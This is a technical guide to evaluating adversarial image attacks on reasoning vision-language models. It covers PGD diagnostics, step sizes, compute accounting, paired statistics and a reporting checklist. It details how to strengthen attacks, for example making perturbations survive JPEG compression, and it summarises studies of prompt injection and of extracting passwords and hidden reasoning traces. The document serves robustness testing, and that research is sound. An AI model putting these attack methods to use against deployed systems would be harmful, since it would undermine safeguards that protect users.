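More steps or restarts shouldn't make an attack weaker if the attacker keeps the best image found. *WITCHcraft* (2020) reports that a small-image classifier adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 47.04% under 20 steps of PGD, 45.29% under 100 steps, and 45.21% under 20 steps with ten restarts. Adding steps and adding restarts each lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, to nearly the same level, which suggests that PGD was close to its limit. If going from 20 to 100 steps had lowered accuracy by 20 points, the 20-step figure would have badly overstated the model's robustness.

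A poor step size matters most when the attack is short. *WITCHcraft* tested a version of PGD with a random step size for each pixel. After 20 steps, this version lowered accuracy to 45.92%, 1.1 points below ordinary PGD, but after 100 steps the two were within 0.1 points of each other.

These runs can agree even if the attack is weak, because they all use the same gradient. If that gradient is wrong, adding steps or restarts may not change the result.

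With a reasoning model, the measured success rate also varies by chance. On 200 images with a success rate of about 60%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a fall of 3 points after adding attack steps could be chance. A fall of 15 points suggests a problem with the attack. The attacker may be saving the last image instead of the best one, choosing images based on a few lucky runs, or using steps that are too large.

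### Compare with transfer attacks and random noise

PGD should do at least as well as a transfer attack, and it should beat random noise of the same size. If it does worse than either, the gradients are probably poor. The evaluator can then start PGD from the image that did better and check whether PGD improves on it.

In the robot experiments, white-box attacks passed this test. RD-VLA, the model that reasons in vectors, completed 65.2% of its tasks when Trinh and colleagues attacked it with one-step perturbations made on DeepThinkVLA, and none when they ran ten-step PGD on RD-VLA itself. PGD with ε = 8/255 also did more damage to all three robot models than random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that standard deviation is 51/255, over six times the PGD budget.

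An attack that doesn't use gradients gives a further check, but its failure is weak evidence. Trinh and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain why OpenVLA-OFT, which has no reasoning stage, resists one-step attacks. Part of their evidence is Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that help. With 100 tries, it left the robot's task success at 95.5%, compared with 96.5% without an attack. If Square Attack had beaten PGD, that would have shown that PGD was weak. But 100 tries is very few for a search over so many pixels, so its failure may only mean that the search was too short.

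Randomness makes gradient-free searches even harder. Square Attack compares the score before and after each change, but a reasoning model's score can rise or fall just because the model wrote a different trace. Both PGD and a gradient-free attack can therefore fail against a model that isn't robust.

### Hold one trace fixed and check the loss

Next, the evaluator removes the sampling by freezing one trace and running PGD against it. On a model without adversarial training, and with a large ε, the loss should fall close to zero. If it hardly moves, the code most likely has a bug, such as a preprocessing step that blocks the gradient, stored vectors reused as constants, or a sign error.

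The attacker can find these mistakes with a small calculation. If every pixel moves by a tiny amount h against the sign of its gradient, the loss should fall by about h times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. For example, if that sum is 500 and h is 0.0001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the loss should fall by about 0.05. If it falls by only 0.01, the gradient is wrong or incomplete.

This test needs 32-bit numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, or one pixel level, so a change of 0.0001 would usually be rounded away. The same rounding can erase small PGD steps in a real attack, so it is better to store the perturbation in 32 bits even if the model runs in 16.

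If the loss falls on the fixed reasoning trace but the model still answers correctly when it generates its own reasoning, the gradient code probably works. The next thing to check is what changes between the optimiser and the final test.

### Save the image and sample again

During optimisation, the attacked image is usually an array of fractional numbers. But the attack has to work when a user uploads the image as a file with whole-number pixel values, the model's own software resizes it, and the model samples a new trace.

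Measuring success after each stage helps locate the cause of a failure. Suppose the attack succeeds in 70% of free runs on the array in memory, 69% after the array is saved and reloaded as an 8-bit PNG file, 35% after the original image processor, and 33% with new random seeds. The processor accounts for nearly all of the loss. The attacker should then check the differentiable copy of the processor used during optimisation, because it probably differs from the original.

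Saving the image as 8-bit changes each pixel value by at most half a level. This is minor when ε is 16/255, but it is a quarter of the budget when ε is 2/255, the value Xu and colleagues use in their main tests. If the original pixel values and every attack step are whole numbers of levels, no rounding occurs.

Compression can have a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified 25% of ImageNet-D images under a PGD attack at ε = 2/255. JPEG compression raised this to 51%, and random changes to the images raised it to 55%. Such large gains from simple steps suggest that the perturbations relied on fine detail and that an attacker could make them more robust. If the deployed system compresses images, the attacker should include compression in the optimisation before anyone credits it as a defence.

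If success disappears only on new seeds, the attacker probably chose the image on too few free runs.

### Checks for models that reason

Comparing forced and free-running success helps locate the problem. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time after the trace used in optimisation but 30% of the time in free runs, the model probably no longer writes that trace. If both rates are near zero, the attack isn't changing the answer directly, and the evaluator should go back to the held trace. If free-running success is higher, the perturbation works mainly by changing the reasoning.

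To test whether outdated gradients are weakening the attack, the evaluator can run it on the same images with a new trace every 50, 10 and 1 steps, keeping the total number of steps the same. If success climbs from 20% to 35% to 50%, outdated traces were holding the attack back, and even 50% may be an underestimate, so the evaluator should next average over more traces. If success stays flat, outdated traces were not the main problem. If success falls as the traces get fresher, the gradients have probably become too noisy, and the evaluator should use more traces per step or smaller steps.

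Comparing success rates by trace length can reveal another weakness in the attack. Suppose the attack succeeds in 60% of runs with short traces and 10% of runs with long ones. Longer reasoning may be protecting the model, or the attack may only have learned to exploit short traces. The evaluator can test this with a loss that pushes the model to stop reasoning early, so the attack doesn't have to work over a long trace. The evaluator should also compare trace lengths with those on clean images and check how many attacked runs hit the token limit.

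It is also worth having someone who can't see the final answers sort the traces by whether they describe the original object, the target object or something else.

- If the trace describes a football and the answer is "ball", the perturbation has barely affected the model. The attack may be weak, or the image encoder may be robust.
- If the trace describes a football and the answer is "cube", the attack changed the answer directly.
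- If the trace describes a cube and the answer is "cube", the attack changed what the model reports seeing.
- If the trace begins by describing a cube and the answer is "ball", the model recovered from the attack while reasoning.

The last pattern is the best evidence that reasoning itself defends the model. If an attack rarely succeeds but almost all of its failures follow the first pattern, the low success rate is little evidence about reasoning, because the reasoning had nothing to correct. In the weevil example from McDonald and colleagues, the ordinary model's later reasoning worked from a false description, so it had little chance to recover.

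### Step sizes and step limits

These checks raise two questions about McDonald and colleagues' white-box results. For the attack on the picture of baseball players, they report a step size of 0.1 and ε = 16/255, but no unit for the step. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε is about 0.063, so a single step would exceed the entire perturbation budget. No public code seems to be available to confirm the unit. The table shows what 0.1 would mean in four plausible units.

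| Unit of the step size | Size in pixel levels | Steps from the original value to the edge of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 | 25.5 | 1 |
| Pixels after the image encoder's usual rescaling | About 7 | 3 |
| A fraction of ε | 1.6 | 10 |
| Pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 | 0.1 | 160 |

The rescaling row assumes the standard CLIP encoder, which divides colour values by about 0.27. Using either the rescaled unit or the fraction of ε would give a reasonable attack.

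With the settings in the first row, PGD would be very crude. The first step would move a pixel to the edge of the allowed perturbation, 16 levels from its original value. A step back would move it 25.5 levels, to 9.5 levels on the other side. Ignoring the limits of the valid pixel range, the pixel could only be 16 or 9.5 levels above or below its original value. The attack can still work, since strong perturbations often push many pixels to the edge, but the attacker couldn't make small corrections.

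The last row is unlikely if the object-naming experiments used the same step size and started from the original image. A pixel could then move at most 10 levels in 100 steps, so budgets of 16/255 and 64/255 would give identical results. But for FARE-LLaVA, the attack needed 17.8 steps at the smaller budget and 8.3 at the larger one.

The unit matters most for Delta2-LLaVA, where the attack stalled at a loss of about 21 with the specification and the prefilled description. If the steps were too large, a better attack might narrow the gap between the two prompts.

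Rerunning the attack with step sizes of ε/4, ε/10 and 1/255, and with steps that shrink during the run, would help show whether the attack or the model causes the plateau. It would also help to start one run from the best image found with the plain prompt, where the loss reached 12.4. If every run stalls near 21, the plateau probably comes from the model. If any run reaches 13, most of the apparent benefit of the specification came from the attack.

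The second question concerns the 100-step limit in the object-naming experiments. At ε = 16/255 and without the specification, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA averaged 98.6 steps, with a standard error of 1.4. These numbers fit a single success, with every failure counted as 100 steps. In that case, the average falls below 100 by the number of steps the successful run saved divided by the number of runs, and the standard error equals the same amount. Here both are 1.4. With 24 runs, the one success would have come at about step 66.

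If McDonald and colleagues treated failures this way throughout, every average that includes a failure is a lower bound. For example, the average of 63.2 steps for Delta2-LLaVA with five copies of the description and ε = 64/255 could come from eight settings that averaged 44.8 steps and four failures counted as 100 steps each. If those four would have needed 250 steps each, the true average would be about 113.

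The step limit can also make the average level off. At ε = 8/255, FARE-LLaVA's average rose from 63.0 steps with no description to 83.9 with one copy, 89.5 with three and 86.3 with five. The extra copies may have stopped helping, or most attacks may have reached the limit, leaving the average little room to rise.

The step limit hides part of robust models' gain, so it works against the hypothesis that they gain more. It is a bigger problem for claims that a model is robust, because an attack that fails in 100 steps might succeed in 1,000. Reporting the share of attacks that have succeeded by steps 25, 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 would avoid assigning a number to the failures. Researchers should also report the step size, because an attack with smaller steps will usually need more of them.

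### How PDA adapted PGD to random questions

PDA, the defence by Xu and colleagues that rewrites the user's question, shows why adaptive attacks are useful and why they are hard to judge. The full version uses five paraphrases, each with three simpler questions. It combines the three answers for each paraphrase into one result, then takes a majority vote over the five results.

Ordinary PGD uses only one sampled version of the questions. The adaptive attack applies expectation over transformation, so it looks for the perturbation that maximises the average loss,

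max over δ of E_{p,d}[ L(f(x+δ; p, d), y) ]

where p is a random set of paraphrases, d a random way of splitting them, f the defended model and y the correct answer. Xu and colleagues tried averaging over the paraphrases, over the ways of splitting them, and over both. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-D and on VQA-v2, a set of questions about images.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
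|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 25 | 57 | 45 | 75 |
| Averaged over paraphrases | 20 | 53 | 41 | 72 |
| Averaged over splits | 23 | 55 | 40 | 70 |
| Averaged over both | 21 | 54 | 42 | 74 |

Adapting the attack lowered PDA's accuracy by at most 4 points on ImageNet-D and 5 on VQA-v2. Xu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between ordinary PGD and the defence's randomness is not the only reason the defence works. The results support this up to a point, since PDA still led by about 30 points in every row.

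But the averaged attacks lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about as much. That model answers the original question, so averaging over paraphrases should give the attacker no advantage against it. The improvement suggests that ordinary PGD had not reached its limit even without a defence. The attack averaged over both sources of randomness matches PDA most closely, yet on VQA-v2 it did 4 points worse than the attack averaged over splits alone, though more samples per step might change that.

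The results at larger budgets also suggest that the attack is too weak. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered undefended LLaVA's accuracy on VQA-v2 only from 45% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues list LLaVA-v1.5 at 0% on the same benchmark, in a table of adversarial evaluations with budgets no larger than 8/255. The set-ups differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an attack that leaves an undefended model with 39% accuracy needs to be strengthened before it is used to measure a defence.

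The vote can hide an attacker's progress, too. If each of the five paraphrases gave a wrong answer 20% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong 6% of the time. If each were wrong 40% of the time, the majority would be wrong 32% of the time, and at 60% this would rise to 68%. Real errors will be correlated because every question uses the same perturbed image, but the evaluator should still report how often the individual answers are wrong, along with the result of the vote. The vote also has no useful gradient, so an adaptive attacker needs a substitute loss, such as the average loss over the individual answers, and has to check that lowering their accuracy changes the vote.

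Xu and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA that reasons step by step before answering. Under PGD, it scored 53% on ImageNet-D, close to PDA's 57%, but only 51% on VQA-v2. They argue that reasoning can't reliably restore visual evidence that a perturbation has distorted. That explanation fits the small gain on VQA-v2 better than the 28-point gain on ImageNet-D. If the perturbations were made against a model that answers directly, some of the larger gain may come from their failure to transfer to the reasoning version. Attacking the reasoning version itself would test this.

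### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Success levels off below 100% at very large ε | The gradient is broken, or the model is following a security specification | Remove the specification, then show the model a real picture of the target |
| Success falls with more steps or restarts | The steps are too large, or the attacker chose images by luck | Shrink the steps and retest the saved images on new seeds |
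| One step does nearly as well as ten | The gradients are noisy or outdated | Average over more traces and refresh them more often |
| A transfer attack or random noise beats PGD | The gradients are poor, or PGD starts from a bad point | Start PGD from the more successful image |
| The loss does not fall on a held trace | Something blocks the gradient between the pixels and the loss | Compare the predicted and measured change in loss for a tiny step |
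| The loss stops falling early | The steps are too large, or the model resists the attack | Try several step sizes and starting images |
| Many attacks reach the step limit | The limit is too low | Run longer and report the share that has succeeded by each step |
| Forced success is high and free-running success is low | The model now writes a different trace | Refresh the trace, or add a loss on the reasoning |
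| Success keeps rising as the trace is refreshed more often | Outdated traces are holding the attack back | Refresh at every step and average over more traces |
| Success disappears after saving or preprocessing | The perturbation depends on fractional pixel values or on an inexact copy of the processor | Measure success after each stage and optimise through the one that fails |
| Success disappears on new seeds | The attacker chose the image on too few runs | Test each candidate with more free runs |
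| Success is low and most traces still describe the original object | The attack is weak, or the encoder is robust | Attack the same encoder with no reasoning |
| Success stays low after all these checks | The model probably resists this attack | Try a different loss, such as one that ends the reasoning early |

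## Compare reasoning budgets and report the result

The most common question about attacks on these models is whether more reasoning makes a model more robust. To answer it, an evaluator attacks the same model at two or more reasoning budgets. But the budget also affects how well PGD works, how much compute each step takes and how accurate the model is on clean images, so a lower attack success rate at the larger budget can have several causes.

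### Optimise a new attack at each budget

Each reasoning budget needs its own attack, optimised on traces of that length and with the same method of controlling the length, because replaying images optimised for another budget only measures how well the attack transfers.

*RedPhys* (2026) introduces a platform for attacking models that interpret physical scenes and includes a comparison with fixed images. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases with reasoning turned off, set to medium and set to high. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

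| Reasoning | PromptInject (injected instructions) | CoA (visual) | FOA (visual) | PhysPatch (visual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 54.6 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 25.4 |
| Medium | 66.8 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 25.4 |
| High | 66.5 | 53.4 | 48.3 | 25.4 |

Reasoning didn't reduce the success of any of these attacks, and PromptInject succeeded about 12 points more often with it. In the visual attacks, these particular images worked about as well with reasoning on, but that doesn't show how well new images would work if an attacker optimised them for that setting.

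Another limitation of the experiment is that its medium and high reasoning settings produced outputs of nearly the same length. The model averaged 76 output tokens with reasoning off, 1,958 at medium and 2,080 at high. Evaluators should report actual output lengths as well as the settings they requested.

Testing every attack at every budget is useful. Results for attacks tested at the budget they were optimized for measure robustness, and the others measure transfer. The large-budget attack should also use the adversarial image from the small-budget attack as one of its starting points, so that it doesn't miss a perturbation the evaluator already has.

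### Count compute as well as steps

Giving every attack 100 steps can make longer reasoning look more robust than it is. Suppose the gradient has the right sign for a pixel in 60% of steps with short traces but only 55% with long ones, because long traces vary more. If each step moves the pixel by one level, the pixel moves in the right direction by an average of 0.2 levels per step with short traces and 0.1 with long ones. Moving it 16 levels then takes about 80 steps with short traces and 160 with long ones. If both attacks stop at step 100, the attack on short traces has finished, but the attack on long traces has moved the pixel only about 10 levels.

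The evaluator should continue the attack at each reasoning budget until the success rate stops rising, and report the rate at several points during the attack. Zaremba and colleagues plotted success against both the model's reasoning compute and the attacker's resources, which they measured in units such as prompt tokens, queries or optimisation steps. Such a plot is much more informative than a single success rate, but an optimisation step takes more compute when the reasoning trace is longer, so attacks with the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute.

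Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a model with N parameters and a sequence of L tokens, they estimate 2NL FLOPs for a forward pass and twice that for a backward pass. They add the compute for generating responses, for any second model that helps the attacker, and for the model that judges success. They plot the success rate against the average compute per prompt and report how much compute the attack needs to reach 50% success, which they record as infinite if the attack never reaches 50%.

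They also report an "average efficiency", but their formula gives an average success rate, while they report results in success per trillion FLOPs. The compute needed for 50% success is easier to interpret.

The same accounting works for the PGD loop with regenerated traces. The table shows the compute for 100 steps on one image, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs). It assumes a model with 8 billion parameters, 300 tokens for the image and prompt, and one new trace and five free runs every ten steps.

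| Part of the attack | 200-token traces | 4,000-token traces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gradient passes | 2,400 | 20,640 |
| 10 new traces | 80 | 688 |
| 50 free runs | 400 | 3,440 |
| Total | 2,880 | 24,768 |

With the compute for 100 steps at 4,000 tokens, an attacker could run 860 steps at 200 tokens. These estimates are rough. The estimate for the backward pass comes from training, which also computes gradients for the weights. An attack doesn't need those, so the gradient passes may take about a third less compute than the table shows. FLOPs also don't account for memory limits or the slower speed of generation, so GPU hours are worth reporting too.

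An attack can need more compute because each step takes more, even if the model is no more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, the attack that changes one prompt token at a time, on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Reaching 50% success took 20 TFLOPs on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 400 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of this 20-fold increase is because each step takes about 15 times as much compute on the larger model. The larger model was also somewhat more robust, with a success rate after ten steps of 73%, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

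Longer traces also make each attack step take more compute, even if the model is no better at resisting the perturbation. This may deter some attackers, but the defender has to generate the longer trace on every request, whereas the attacker may only need to optimise an image once.

The ranking of two models can also depend on how much compute the attacker has. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used a second language model to rewrite prompts, Qwen3-4B resisted the attacks better than its safety-trained version when the attacker used little compute, but worse when the attacker used a lot. The same reversal could occur between two reasoning budgets, and an evaluator who tested only one amount of attacker compute would miss it.

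Extra compute may not help an attacker who optimises against a different model or reasoning budget from the one being tested. Prompts optimised with GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded against Qwen3-8B only about 15% of the time, and the rate levelled off early. The success rate of images optimised at a small reasoning budget could level off in the same way when the evaluator replays them at a larger one.

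### Separate robustness from accuracy

Reasoning changes a model's accuracy even without an attack. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on ordinary images. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step raised its accuracy on a set of visual mathematics problems from 58% to 65%, but lowered it from 70% to 66% on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding. Having the model repeatedly revise its answer lowered its RealWorldQA accuracy to 48%. An evaluator who counted every error as a successful attack would have recorded a 22-point rise in the attack success rate, even though nobody had attacked the model.

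Sammani and colleagues also found that the models attended most to the image early in the trace and then relied increasingly on their own text. If models do the same with perturbed images, later reasoning may have little chance to correct an early mistake about what the image shows.

At each budget, the evaluator should report accuracy on clean images, accuracy on attacked images, and the attack success rate on images the model gets right when clean. The success rate should use the same images at every budget. Suppose the model gets 140 clean images right at the small budget and 165 at the large one. The additional images are probably harder, and the attack may succeed on them more easily. Including them only at the large budget could hide a benefit of reasoning.

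With sampled decoding, one correct answer isn't enough to select an image. If the model labels a clean image correctly in 80% of runs, the image will usually pass a single test, but the model will still mislabel it in 20% of later runs, even with no perturbation. The evaluator can require nine correct answers out of ten at both budgets, then run the selected clean images again to measure how many errors remain.

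Targeted attacks need a similar control. *RedPhys* subtracts the rate at which the model chooses the target answer without an attack. In a related test on the same model, PhysPatch's success rate was close to the error rate without an attack, so the perturbation may account for little of the 25.4% in the table.

### Compare results image by image

If each image gets one answer, scored right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1−p)/n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 200 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. If the evaluator tested each budget on a different set of 200 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and a 10-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

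Running the same images again does not remove this uncertainty. With K runs per image, the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance in the true success rate between images and W is the average variance between runs on the same image. More runs reduce only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 200 images, the standard error falls from 3.5 points with one run to 2.1 with 30, but never below 2.0. If the model is always right on some images and always wrong on the rest, it stays at 3.5 however many runs there are.

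Treating 30 runs on 200 images as 6,000 independent answers would give a standard error of 0.65 points, which is much too small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that only variation between runs matters if the evaluator cares about those exact images. Most evaluators want to know about images they haven't tested, so variation between images matters too.

Using the same images at both budgets makes the comparison more precise, because an image that is hard at one budget tends to be hard at the other. The evaluator calculates the difference in results between budgets for each image, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n, where n is the number of images, to get the standard error. Wang estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to 8, and also averaging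 over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

When each image has only one answer per setting, McNemar's test compares two settings using the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. McDonald and colleagues used it to test whether chain of thought helped on the Attack-Bard images. For FARE-LLaVA on attacked images, their scores and p-value of 0.0046 imply that reasoning corrected about 32 errors and introduced about 13. If reasoning made no difference, those roughly 45 changes should split about evenly between corrections and new errors.

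For LLaVA, the same calculation gives about 27 errors corrected and 14 introduced, with a p-value of 0.042. McDonald and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the gains for LLaVA and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B (p = 0.013) would also count as significant. Their finding that only adversarially trained models benefit significantly therefore depends on the threshold.

Neither test checks whether FARE-LLaVA gained more than LLaVA, as the hypothesis requires. The 3-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 4.6 if the gains are independent, so we can't conclude from it that adversarial training increased the benefit of reasoning.

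Several questions about one photograph, or several perturbed versions of it, are not independent either. Miller found that treating related questions as independent could make the standard error three times too small. He also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items.

### Why the threat model can reverse the result

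Wu and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using forced budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In one test, 500 prompts each contained an unrelated question hidden in the data. For example, the model had to explain a law, but the text about the law ended by asking what a book is mainly made of. The prompt told the model to ignore instructions in the data, and the attack succeeded if the model answered "paper".

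When Wu and colleagues scored only the final answer, QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of these attacks with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. In another test, the attacker tried to extract a secret password from the model's instructions, and QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

These gains are too large to be due to chance, so they are good evidence that reasoning helps against these prompts. But the prompts were the same at every budget, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use specially designed attacks, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help against prompts optimised for each budget.

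The decoding settings may have contributed too. Wu and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. If a long trace mentions "paper", the penalty could make the model less likely to repeat the word in its answer. Rerunning the test without the penalty would show whether this matters.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the trace, rather than the answer, contained what the attacker wanted. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to the hidden questions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. In the password test, it fell by roughly 60%.

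Their explanation is that each extra token gives the model another chance to reveal something. If every token had a 0.01% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In practice the risk will vary from token to token, since a model may be most likely to mention the password when it first restates its instructions.

Both results can be true of the same response. Suppose the model notes in its trace that the hidden question is about books, works out that the answer is paper, and decides to ignore the question. It has resisted an attacker who wanted to change its final answer. But if the hidden text were a password and the attacker could read the trace, the same kind of reasoning would have revealed the password. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the trace result less worrying for injected instructions than for secrets.

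Hiding the trace doesn't always prevent this. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also do what the attacker wants before it answers. In a simulated test of this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000. The tested models had no built-in tool use, so this is only preliminary evidence about models that have it.

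If a white-box image attack is meant to make the model answer "cube", the evaluator should score the answer. A mention of "cube" in the reasoning trace alone doesn't count as a success, even though the attacker uses traces to compute gradients. The evaluator should score the whole response if the attacker wants the model to call a tool during its reasoning.

### A worked comparison of two budgets

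Suppose an evaluator tests an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters at budgets of 200 and 4,000 reasoning tokens. The model chooses a label for each of 200 photographs, and any wrong label counts as a successful attack. The attacks use ε = 8/255 and run for up to 800 steps, with the same refresh interval and free runs as in the compute table. The evaluator scores each final image with ten new free runs.

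The model passes the clean test at both budgets on 130 of the photographs. All the numbers in the table are invented percentages.

| Measure | Tested at 200 tokens | Tested at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 200 clean images | 72 | 81 |
| Accuracy on all 200 images, new attack at each budget | 15 | 22 |
| Errors on the 130 images, new clean runs | 2 | 2 |
| Success on the 130 images, attack optimised at 200 tokens | 78 | 40 |
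| Success on the 130 images, attack optimised at 4,000 tokens | 66 | 73 |
| Success on the 130 images, new attack stopped at step 100 | 75 | 58 |

An evaluator who only replayed the 200-token images would see success fall from 78% to 40% and might conclude that longer reasoning had removed about half of the vulnerability. With a new attack at each budget, the rates are 78% and 73%, so most of the apparent benefit came from images that didn't transfer to the longer budget.

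If the differences between budgets have a standard deviation of 40 points across the 130 images, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 3.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so longer reasoning may have helped a little, or not at all. The evaluator can conclude that the model is still highly vulnerable at 4,000 tokens, but not that longer reasoning has no effect.

The difference may also shrink if the attack runs for more steps. Suppose attack success with a 200-token budget stayed at 78% from step 400 onwards, while success with a 4,000-token budget was still rising, from 70% at step 400 to 73% at step 800. The 73% would then be a lower bound on what PGD can achieve at the larger budget.

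In this example, the attack needs more compute when the model reasons for longer. Running 100 steps at 4,000 tokens takes about 25,000 TFLOPs per image and succeeds 58% of the time, while running 800 steps at 200 tokens takes about 23,000 TFLOPs and succeeds 78% of the time. An attacker with 198,000 TFLOPs per image would reach 73% at 4,000 tokens.

If the new attack at 4,000 tokens had succeeded only 20% of the time, it would have done worse than the replayed images, and the evaluator would have had to strengthen it before attributing the low success rate to the reasoning.

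### What to report

Small software details can change the result as much as the reasoning budget does. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable settings. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with Meta's chat template (the text that marks where each message begins and ends) and 85% with Hugging Face's. With Meta's template, storing the weights in 8 bits lowered success to 71%, and removing the system message lowered it to 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2, handling a whitespace token incorrectly reduced the success rate by 28%.

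Evaluators should keep these settings the same at every budget and publish them. They should also publish the results for each image, so that other researchers can run paired tests.

Crashed runs need particular care because long traces are more likely to exhaust GPU memory. Suppose 20 of the 130 attacks at the larger budget crash and 84 of the other 110 succeed. Leaving out the crashes gives a success rate of 76%, but the true rate could be from 65% to 80%, depending on how many of the crashed attacks would have succeeded. Rerunning those attacks on a machine with more memory would show the true rate.

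| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker can change and read, and whether success depends on the answer, the trace or a tool call |
| Images | How many there are, how the evaluator chose them, how many the model gets right when clean at every budget, and which ones share a source photograph |
| Traces | Whether the attack freezes or regenerates them, how many it uses per step, how often it refreshes them, and what it does with unfinished ones |
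| Prefill | The exact text, including end-of-reasoning markers, inserted words and answer openings, and whether the attack and the final test use the same text |
| Decoding | Temperature, sampling limits, repetition penalty, maximum output, chat template, system message and numerical precision |
| Seeds | Separate seeds for optimising the attack, choosing the final image and scoring it, with the number of runs for each |
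| Reasoning budgets | Requested and actual trace lengths, the method of controlling them, and the share of runs that reach the limit |
| Attack settings | Loss, ε, step size with its unit, starting images and number of restarts |
| Stopping rule | The maximum number of steps, whether the attack stops at its first success, and how the attacker picks the final image |
| Failed runs | The number of unsuccessful attacks, missing answers and crashes, and how the evaluator counts each |
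| Attacker's compute | Success rates at several numbers of steps, with total FLOPs and GPU hours |
| Results | Clean accuracy, attacked accuracy, success on images the model gets right when clean, and the paired difference between budgets with its 95% interval |
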